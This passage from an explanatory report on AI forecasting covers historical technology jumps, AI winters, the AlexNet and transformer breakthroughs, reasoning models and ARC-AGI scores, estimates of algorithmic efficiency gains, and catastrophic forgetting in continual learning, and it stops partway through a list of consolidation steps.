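AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, because results in programming and mathematics are easier to check.

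### What drives the result

The result depends most on how quickly AI software is becoming more efficient. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Researchers' estimates of this growth range from about 10% to more than threefold a year. They have a better idea of how fast staff numbers are growing, although not every employee is a researcher.

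The assumptions about fixed hardware are harder to check, because companies have kept buying more of it. Nobody outside the labs knows how much the labs spend on AI labour for research, or how much less their researchers would discover if the labs stopped adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Such a trial would be expensive. A cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

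Even that would not test whether many copies of a mediocre researcher can replace an excellent one. The basic equation assumes they can, because it counts research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model avoids the problem between tasks but still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. It therefore leaves out the possibility that AI with much better judgement than any person could find improvements that no number of ordinary researchers would.

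## What the history of technology and AI shows about jumps and stalls

Nobody has observed the conditions that the equations for an intelligence explosion describe, so history can't test the equations directly. But it can show how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends and what those jumps had in common. The largest study of this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept extending until 2020.

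### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they then chose measures, such as the longest bridge span, that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable historical data. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

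For each new record, they calculated how many years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure rises by two units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new machine raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years.

A jump counted as large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress, and as robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Another 53 produced smaller or less clear jumps of at least ten years.

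Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) suggests several possible reasons, including newly discovered physics, a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass.

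The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, brought about 350 years' worth of progress at once in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. It needed no new physics. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but it could not fly far. Planes kept getting faster, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could cover some 1,600 miles. The plane that did so was about four times as fast as the best liner.

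This resembles the reliability thresholds of gradual integration. Someone who had tracked the range of planes could have seen the jump coming. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and any rocket that could reach another continent had to be much faster than a plane.

Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new material raised the highest temperature at which anything could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) by 140 years' worth of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking.

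### The conclusion about AI, and its weaknesses

AI Impacts found no convincing argument that general AI is more likely than other technologies to bring a large jump, but it considers the question open. It described the rate of such jumps in technology generally as extremely low. *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) introduced this list of arguments two years before the full count. The count changed Grace's mind somewhat, because large jumps turned out to be more common than expected, though still not very common.

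On average, each trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. A random sample of trends would be much more informative, but good historical data are scarce.

Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on the measure. Features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was a jump of about 2,000 years for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was quicker for messages over about 1,400 words.

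AI Impacts explains in theory why measures of value might be smoother. If crossing a threshold would make a product far more valuable, companies should be willing to spend heavily to cross it early, and the extra cost offsets much of the gain. A jump in a test score is therefore more likely than an equally large jump in what AI is worth to its users. This assumes, however, that companies can see the threshold in advance.

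Extrapolation also requires judgement. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of trend if one expects steady growth, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one extends the accelerating curve that warships had been following. *Description vs simulated prediction* gives the example of steamship crossings, which might have seemed to be improving exponentially when planes arrived. Later voyages showed that the improvement was linear, so the jump to flight looks much larger in hindsight than it would have to a forecaster at the time.

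Measuring jumps in years creates a further problem for AI. In a field that improves by 1% a year, a 100-year jump is only a 2.7-fold improvement. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a ten-year jump is a 59,000-fold improvement, and a 100-year jump is an improvement of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times. No advance in AI could plausibly count as large on that scale, but one that fell far short could still be dangerous.

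The method also leaves out most of what the second pathway predicts. Because the researchers subtract the years that have passed, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once counts as no jump. A discovery that only returned AI to its old trend after a stall would therefore not be counted, however sudden it felt.

### The AI winters

AI has had two long periods of disappointment, known as AI winters. In the 1960s some leading researchers expected machines to match people within a generation. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. But programs that solved small puzzles failed on realistic problems, which had far more possibilities to search. The mathematician James Lighthill made this criticism in a 1973 report for the British government, which then cut most of its support for AI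 research. American military funding fell soon afterwards.

The recovery came from expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write down after interviewing specialists. Researchers at Stanford had begun one for chemistry, DENDRAL, in 1965. Then, around 1980, companies found profitable uses for these systems, such as checking that a customer's computer order included all the right parts. Funding returned quickly, but each system improved slowly, as people added rules.

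By the late 1980s many companies had found these systems expensive to maintain and unreliable in cases that the rules didn't cover. Ordinary computers also became powerful enough to replace the specialised machines that AI companies sold, and funding collapsed again. Researchers ended this second winter through steady gains during the 1990s with statistical methods that learned from data, rather than through any single discovery. Many of these methods dated from the 1970s or earlier.

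Neither winter is a good example of the stall in the second pathway, because investors pulled out after AI fell short of what researchers had promised, and some abilities kept improving without them. AI Impacts' data on computer chess begin in 1984 and cover the whole second winter, and Grace describes the trend as so smooth that a point four years ahead of it stands out. The winters do support the earlier doubt that spending would keep growing through a stall. They also show that the right method can be neglected for a long time. In 1986, just before the second winter, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which developers still use to train neural networks.

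### Image recognition in 2012

Few computer vision researchers took neural networks seriously before 2012. Manning's *The AlexNet Moment* describes how engineers instead usually chose by hand which features of an image a program should look for. In the annual ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses at what each photograph showed. The best programs were wrong 28.2% of the time in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, cut this to 16.4%.

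AlexNet's basic design was at least 14 years old. Like LeNet, it was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates LeNet to about 1998, and banks used related networks to read handwritten cheques. AlexNet included some new training techniques, but the main difference was scale. Its developers trained a much larger network on more than a million labelled photographs, using two gaming graphics cards.

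The error rate had been falling by 2.4 points a year, so a fall of 9.4 points equaled about four years of progress, or a jump of three years after subtracting the year that had passed. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gets four or six years using other scales, which account for errors becoming harder to remove as fewer remain. But two earlier contests are hardly enough to establish a trend.

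Progress then sped up. According to KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash*, the vast majority of entries used deep neural networks by 2013, and the error rate was down to 6.7% in 2014, close to the 5.1% of a practised person. The case partly supports both sides of the argument about a missing algorithm. Most of the field was pursuing the wrong approach, as Byrnes expects, but a weaker version of the right one had existed for years and was already useful, as Christiano expects.

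### The transformer from 2017

Before 2017, most neural networks for language processed a sentence one word at a time, carrying forward a summary of the earlier words. Researchers generally assumed a network had to work in sequence to handle word order. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention, which let a translation program use whichever words in the original were most relevant. Three years later, researchers at Google removed the sequential part and kept the attention. Their model, the transformer, could process all the words of a training passage at once, which suited the chips developers were using.

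The transformer's first results were good but not startling. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it scored 28.4, about two points above the previous best, and took less computation to train. The larger effects came as developers scaled it up, with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Most people outside the field noticed only when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more than five years after the discovery.

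The advance that led to today's models produced only a small jump in capability by itself. Its full effect came later, with bigger computers. A new method would face a shorter delay if there were a compute overhang, meaning that much of the computing power it needed already existed.

### The plateau worry and reasoning models

By 2024 many developers expected that training larger models on more text would keep producing better ones. That November, news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company had hoped. Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

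In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that progress towards general intelligence had stalled from 2020 to early 2024. Their evidence was scores on ARC-AGI, a test Chollet designed in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold over this period while the best score on the test stayed around 34%. On other measures, these were years of rapid progress. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023, an outlier at launch, and no model since has kept the top place on Epoch AI's capabilities index for nearly as long.

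OpenAI had already released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, that September. Researchers had known since 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning first. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, hinted in June 2023 that his company was working on combining language models with search. OpenAI's advance was using reinforcement learning to make models much better at reasoning at length. It announced the next version, o3, in December 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, o3 had about ten times as much reasoning training as o1.

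Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an estimate that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. But Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls such estimates highly uncertain, because few pairs of models differ only in their reasoning training.

On the capabilities index, the change looks more like a new growth rate than a jump. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The record rose by about 10.4 points in the seven months between the release of o1-mini that September and the public version of o3. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 1.7 years. This makes it a jump of a little over a year beyond the seven months that passed, not counting any gain o1-mini had made over earlier models.

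Reasoning models may not explain the whole acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change on its index to April 2024, five months before the o1 preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds that the length of tasks models can complete began growing faster earlier still, around February or March, and that several models without reasoning are on the faster trend. One of Epoch AI's four measures, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, shows no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions.

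### The rise on ARC-AGI

The same advance looks far more sudden on ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a score of 87.5% for a preview of o3.

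Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring, as with many emergent abilities, because ARC-AGI gives no credit for a partly correct grid. Suppose a model's odds of solving a task double at regular intervals. Seven doublings take it from 0.04% to 5%, which looks like almost no progress on a test with 100 tasks. The next seven take it from 5% to 87%, so a steady improvement would look like a long stall followed by a breakthrough.

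This doesn't explain the whole rise, because the climb from about zero to 5% took four years and the rest took about seven months. But the first and last scores also come from very different conditions. The table gives results on the same 100 tasks.

| System | How it worked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One direct answer | 5% |
| o1-preview | One answer after reasoning | 18% |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's scaffold | Wrote and tested thousands of programs per task | 43% |
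| o3 preview | 6 samples per task, $26 per task | 75.7% |
| o3 preview | 1,024 samples per task, about $4,560 per task | 87.5% |
| Public o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning setting | 53% |

Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's ARC-AGI score from 5% to 43% without changing its weights, by having it write computer programs and keeping those that worked on the examples. Another entrant reached 53.6%. The o3 preview's 75.7% was 22 points above that entrant's score, compared with 71 points above GPT-4o's original 5%. Even in 2020, a combination of all the entries in the first ARC-AGI competition, none of which relied on a language model, could have scored 49% on a separate set of tasks.

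OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public practice tasks. The version it released in April 2025 was not directly trained on them and used less computation per answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released version scored 41% to 53%, depending on the setting.

o3 was still a real advance. ARC Prize called it a genuine breakthrough and argued that putting more computation into GPT-4 could not have produced these results. o3 also raised the record on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 25%, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*. But the advance combined a method that researchers had been developing for years with much more computation, and ARC-AGI made its effect appear within a few months.

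The pattern then repeated on a harder second version of ARC-AGI. The public o3 scored under 3% on it, but by February 2026 the best model had reached 84.6%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). The best score on the first version was by then 96%, at about $7 a task. Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the fall in cost to models making fewer parallel attempts.

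### What a base rate can establish

Forecasts can start from the historical frequency of large, robust jumps, which is 0.1% a year for a given trend, or about 1% a decade. AI has many abilities worth tracking, and if 20 of them moved independently, the chance that at least one would jump in a decade would be about 18%. A forecaster should therefore not be surprised if one of these abilities jumps, but would need specific evidence to expect a jump in AI as a whole.

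Past jumps in technology have come from new physical principles, sudden increases in spending, and steady trends that crossed a threshold. A sudden increase in spending seems less likely to cause a jump in AI, because companies already spend so much on it. A trend crossing a threshold seems more likely to cause one, and people can sometimes anticipate the crossing by tracking the right quantity.

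A base rate is much weaker evidence about processes that the sample doesn't contain, and none of the 38 trends concerned a technology that could do the research needed to improve itself. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate. That is a good reason for initial doubt, but it can't settle whether AI's returns to research are above or below the dividing line. Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years.

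Copying an existing design might also be an exception. *Discontinuous paths* predicts that technology will progress smoothly in almost every case, but suggests that emulating a human brain could bring a jump, because engineers would in effect be copying a finished technology. Byrnes's algorithm would be an intermediate case. Evolution has already built it, but researchers would have to understand how it works before they could use it, and they might work that out piece by piece.

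## Measurements of where algorithmic progress comes from

Researchers have tried to find out whether AI's past gains in algorithmic efficiency came mostly from a few large discoveries or from hundreds of small improvements. Another large discovery would not be surprising if a few large ones produced most of the gains, but one big enough to cause a jump would break with the field's recent past if the gains came from small improvements.

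### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so most researchers infer it from the performance gains that added compute doesn't explain. They collect models from different years, record how well each performs and how much compute its developer used, and fit an equation with one term for compute and another for the date. The date term is their estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

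In both cases the remainder includes everything the equation leaves out, such as better training data. The two terms are also hard to separate, because later developers had both better algorithms and more computation.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used a simpler method for image recognition, measuring how much computation newer designs needed to match AlexNet's performance. By 2019 they needed 44 times less than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Genewein and colleagues put the rate for vision at about threefold a year, drawing on this study and a later one. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had improved by a factor of 2.8 a year since 2012. The 22,000-fold total that Byrnes discusses comes from this estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for the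 overlap between compute and algorithms could make that total about ten times smaller.

Long-run estimates are difficult because benchmarks wear out. Early models score close to zero on a hard test, and within a few years the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

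score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so a computer can find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. The fit gives the original GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65.

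They then split capability into a part that comes from computation and a part that doesn't:

C = k × ln(compute) + b

The number k is what extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms therefore did as much as multiplying computation by

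e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total, so by this estimate algorithms accounted for a little over half of that gain.

The weak point is k, because Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. Two of the families imply that algorithms improved four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Including statistical uncertainty, the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

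The same scale can also be used to detect sudden progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but their method also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed.

### Taking the gains apart

Gundlach and colleagues measured this more directly by training small language models with and without particular innovations and comparing how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well. The innovations included new optimisers (the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights) and new ways of giving the model each word's position in a sentence. Most improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains together would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all of the innovations was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none,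 evidently because many of them help with the same problems.

They then checked whether the gains depend on scale by training three kinds of model at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters: an LSTM, which reads words in sequence and was the main kind of language network before the transformer; a transformer without most of the refinements made since 2017; and a modern transformer. The two transformers improved at nearly the same rate as computation grew, so the refinements were worth about as much at every size tested. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed about 8 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

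The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a formula for how developers should divide extra computation between a larger model and more training text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues worked out the formula in 2020, but it gave too little to text, and researchers fixed it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency lost to the mistake rather than measuring it, and the loss grows as models get larger.

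The reconstruction below extends all these results to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical large compute budget in 2023. The last column counts doublings because the factors multiply.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Correct balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 | 12% |
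| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

By this count, one discovery accounted for more than eight of nearly twelve doublings. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers extrapolated from tiny models to budgets far larger than their own, and an earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. Hardly anyone has tried to find the best way to train a large LSTM, and a well-tuned one might close some of the gap with the transformer. But when the researchers varied the difference between the two slopes by a quarter, the transformer and the 2022 correction still accounted for most of the gain.

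This makes a smooth record of progress harder to interpret. Hernandez and Brown quote a 2013 review by Grace, which found that algorithms for chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem had improved fairly smoothly, in small steps. Genewein and colleagues also attribute AI's gains mostly to many incremental changes. But one discovery can also produce a smooth curve if it gives a larger gain at larger scale and developers keep raising their budgets. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same modern design every year with more computation. Without any new invention, the design's efficiency seems to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

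So the steady trend is weak evidence against large discoveries. If developers had found the transformer only in 2023, with the hardware already in place, the 352-fold gain would have equalled about 2.4 years of growth in effective compute at 11.25-fold a year. This estimate is probably too high, because researchers would have kept improving the LSTM in the meantime.

### What a small experiment can miss

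Researchers usually try new ideas on small models, because large runs are expensive. If an idea's benefit grows with scale, a small test will understate it. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* in which a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in computation, that proportion is about 29%, and it can be used to estimate the advantage at smaller and larger scales.

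| Computation used in the test | Efficiency compared with the old design |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.4 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.7 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 1.8 |
| 10²⁵ | 4 |

A university group working at 10¹⁶ operations would find that the new design needs 2.5 times as much computation as the old one, and would probably drop it. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods may exist, and conclude that limits on computation would hold back the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

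The remedy is to test an idea at several sizes and see whether its advantage grows. This takes careful measurement, because small differences in slope are easy to confuse with noise. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared training recipes from different years and found that the NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's at every budget except the largest, where it lost. They suspect that noise in the test caused the reversal.

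On the second pathway, a discovery like the transformer could therefore be published and look like a minor improvement for some time. The companies with the most computation would be the most likely to notice its value, and outsiders might learn of its value only from a finished model. A small experiment should be enough to reveal Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, however, because he expects it to work with very little computation.

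Scale also affects how fast progress appears. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new method with one that is only a few months old, at nearly the same scale. If so, growing budgets would account for little of the measured efficiency gains, and estimates of the returns to research would need only a small correction.

### Data counted as algorithms

Most of these methods count gains from better training text as algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, which learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, with the later model Qwen3, which learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks, but Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would easily win on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody uses as a test.

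Patel and Han measured the contributions of training text and training recipes separately. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on every combination, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the computation, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped only as much as using 3.7 times. Multiplied together, those gains would come to about 44 times, but switching both gave only about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap.

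Better data came from many improvements in how people collected and filtered web pages, so this result supports the view that progress is incremental. But it may not hold for the largest models, because bad text uses up capacity that is scarce in a small model and plentiful in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

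The recipes improved by 24% a year, close to the 30% that Byrnes estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes takes his figure as a sign that researchers would need little time to refine a new paradigm. But Patel and Han think work on recipes mattered mainly because it made large runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An efficiency test on small models can't detect this benefit. If a new kind of AI needed similar engineering before it could run on thousands of chips, its first strong version would take longer than Byrnes expects.

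This source of progress is also limited, because most of the newer collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, and filtering can't keep improving a fixed stock of text. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which companies now use widely. Greenblatt pointed out to them that automated researchers could speed up work on data considerably, since they can try a new filter, train a model and check the result.

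Estimates for recent models vary even more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model has fallen by a factor of 16 to 60 per year since 2023, including improvements made after pretraining. A commenter on the essay replied that this result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of computation, which makes any later model that matches them look like a huge advance.

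| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, rebuilt from single innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho's 2024 estimate | Language models, fitted to compute and date, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 joined benchmarks | 6 (1–50) |
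| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Matching an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

These studies measure different things, so their results needn't agree. Even a single method's estimate could change nearly tenfold if some of its assumptions were relaxed, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### What AI companies have disclosed

Companies usually keep their training budgets secret, so outside researchers have to guess one of the two numbers that every fitted estimate needs. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some of these figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier,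 and public estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan still considers computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that "most" leaves room for the very largest models, such as Fable, to have used more.

The figure is surprisingly low, less than five times the 2 × 10²⁵ operations OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. The industry's largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, which would be a 64-fold increase over three years. On Ho and colleagues' scale, five times as much computation adds only about 0.27 units of capability, about a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The Claude models of late 2026 are well beyond GPT-5. Kaplan's statement therefore looks right for these models, even if k is somewhat higher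 than Ho and colleagues estimated.

It also shows that recent algorithmic progress depended less on ever-larger training runs than Gundlach and colleagues' results might suggest. Their study stopped at 2023 and left out reinforcement learning, which produced much of the later progress. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports supporting figures from Kaplan's article. The figures compare each model's pretraining loss (how badly it predicts text before any reinforcement learning) with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index.

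| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's scores rose 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in how well the underlying model predicted text. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better but scored 12 points below o3. A study of pretraining alone would have missed the most important advance of those years. Teaching models to reason at length was arguably one large discovery, though developers needed many smaller improvements to get from o1 to o3.

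Pretraining progress has since sped up too. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and computation, and in smaller part to automation. Pachocki adds that researchers in this field have often missed simple insights for years, and thinks AI could find an "avalanche" of fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027.

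A sevenfold acceleration might suggest a major discovery, but it could also come from much bigger computers or better training text, especially text with more code. OpenAI has not said how much each contributed. It could find out by training its 2025 recipe again with the computation and data of 2026, then changing the recipe, computation or data one at a time, as Gundlach and colleagues did with small models. Only a company with that much computation can run the experiment, and publishing the result would help its competitors.

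## Experiments on models that keep learning

Companies made nearly all of these efficiency gains in training that ended before release. The main obstacle to learning after release is catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the problem to 1989, when researchers found that training a network on a second task could overwrite what it had learned from the first.

### Why new learning overwrites old

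A model with only two weights can show the problem. Suppose it multiplies its first input by the weight u and its second by the weight v, then adds the results. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3.

Both weights start at zero. Training on task A raises them equally, to u = 1 and v = 1, and the model outputs 2. Training on task B then changes only u, because v has no effect when its input is 0. The model reaches u = 3 and outputs 3 on task B, but its output on task A has changed from 2 to 4.

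The model has enough capacity for both tasks, since u = 3 and v = −1 would get both right. But nothing in task B makes the training process lower v. The table shows how the three standard remedies work on this example.

| Method | Weights after both tasks | Answer on A (should be 2) | Answer on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on B alone | 3, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Replay examples of A during training on B | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 |
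| Protect the old weights weakly | 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Protect the old weights strongly | 1.5, 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Freeze the old weights and add one for B | 1, 1, and a new weight of 2 | 2 | 3 |

Replay mixes old data into the new training. It completely solves the problem in this example, and Transformer lists it among the workarounds that AI companies rely on. But developers have to keep the old data and pay to train on some of it again with every update.

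Protection penalises changes to weights that mattered to the old task. In the example, training minimises the squared error on B plus a constant times the squared change in each weight. The constant is 1 for weak protection and 3 for strong. For any constant, the errors on the two tasks add up to 2, so a stronger penalty only moves error from the old task to the new one. This is the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (learning new ones). The trade-off is less severe in a large network, where many weights matter little to any one task. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, estimates how much each weight matters and protects the important ones most.

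Adding capacity leaves the old weights unchanged. The most popular way to do this for LLMs is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Each set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer, but it can't store a large change in skills. The system also has to select the right set for each task, just as the model in the example has to detect when it is doing task B.

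Long training can damage plasticity as well as stability. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training a network on thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row. It got worse at learning new tasks until it did about as well as a much simpler linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, tracks how much each unit in the network contributes and periodically resets a tiny share of the least useful ones to random weights. This gives the network units it can use to learn new tasks. The method preserves the ability to learn but does not by itself prevent forgetting, and the experiments used networks far smaller than current LLMs.

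### Layers that change at different speeds

A transformer in effect has two kinds of memory. Its attention layers use the temporary context, and its other layers hold fixed knowledge from training. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Google researchers, adds memory between these two with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. A fast block might update after every 1,000 pieces of input and a slower one after every 10,000, so the slower block can retain information that the fast one has already overwritten.

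The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle, with between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. It beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea was not new and that the researchers were probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". The lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that it was enough.

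One limit of Hope is that new knowledge still has to fit into the same number of weights. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, add a separate phase in which the model takes in nothing new and consolidates what it has learned. They took the idea from human sleep, when the brain moves recent memories from the hippocampus, which stores them quickly, to the slower-learning cortex. Consolidation takes four steps:

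1. The system calculates the next update to a fast block but does not apply it yet.
2. It sets up a "student", which is the model with that update applied and a small set of new weights in the next slower block.
3. It trains only the new weights, until the student behaves like the model did before the update. The training text comes from the model itself.
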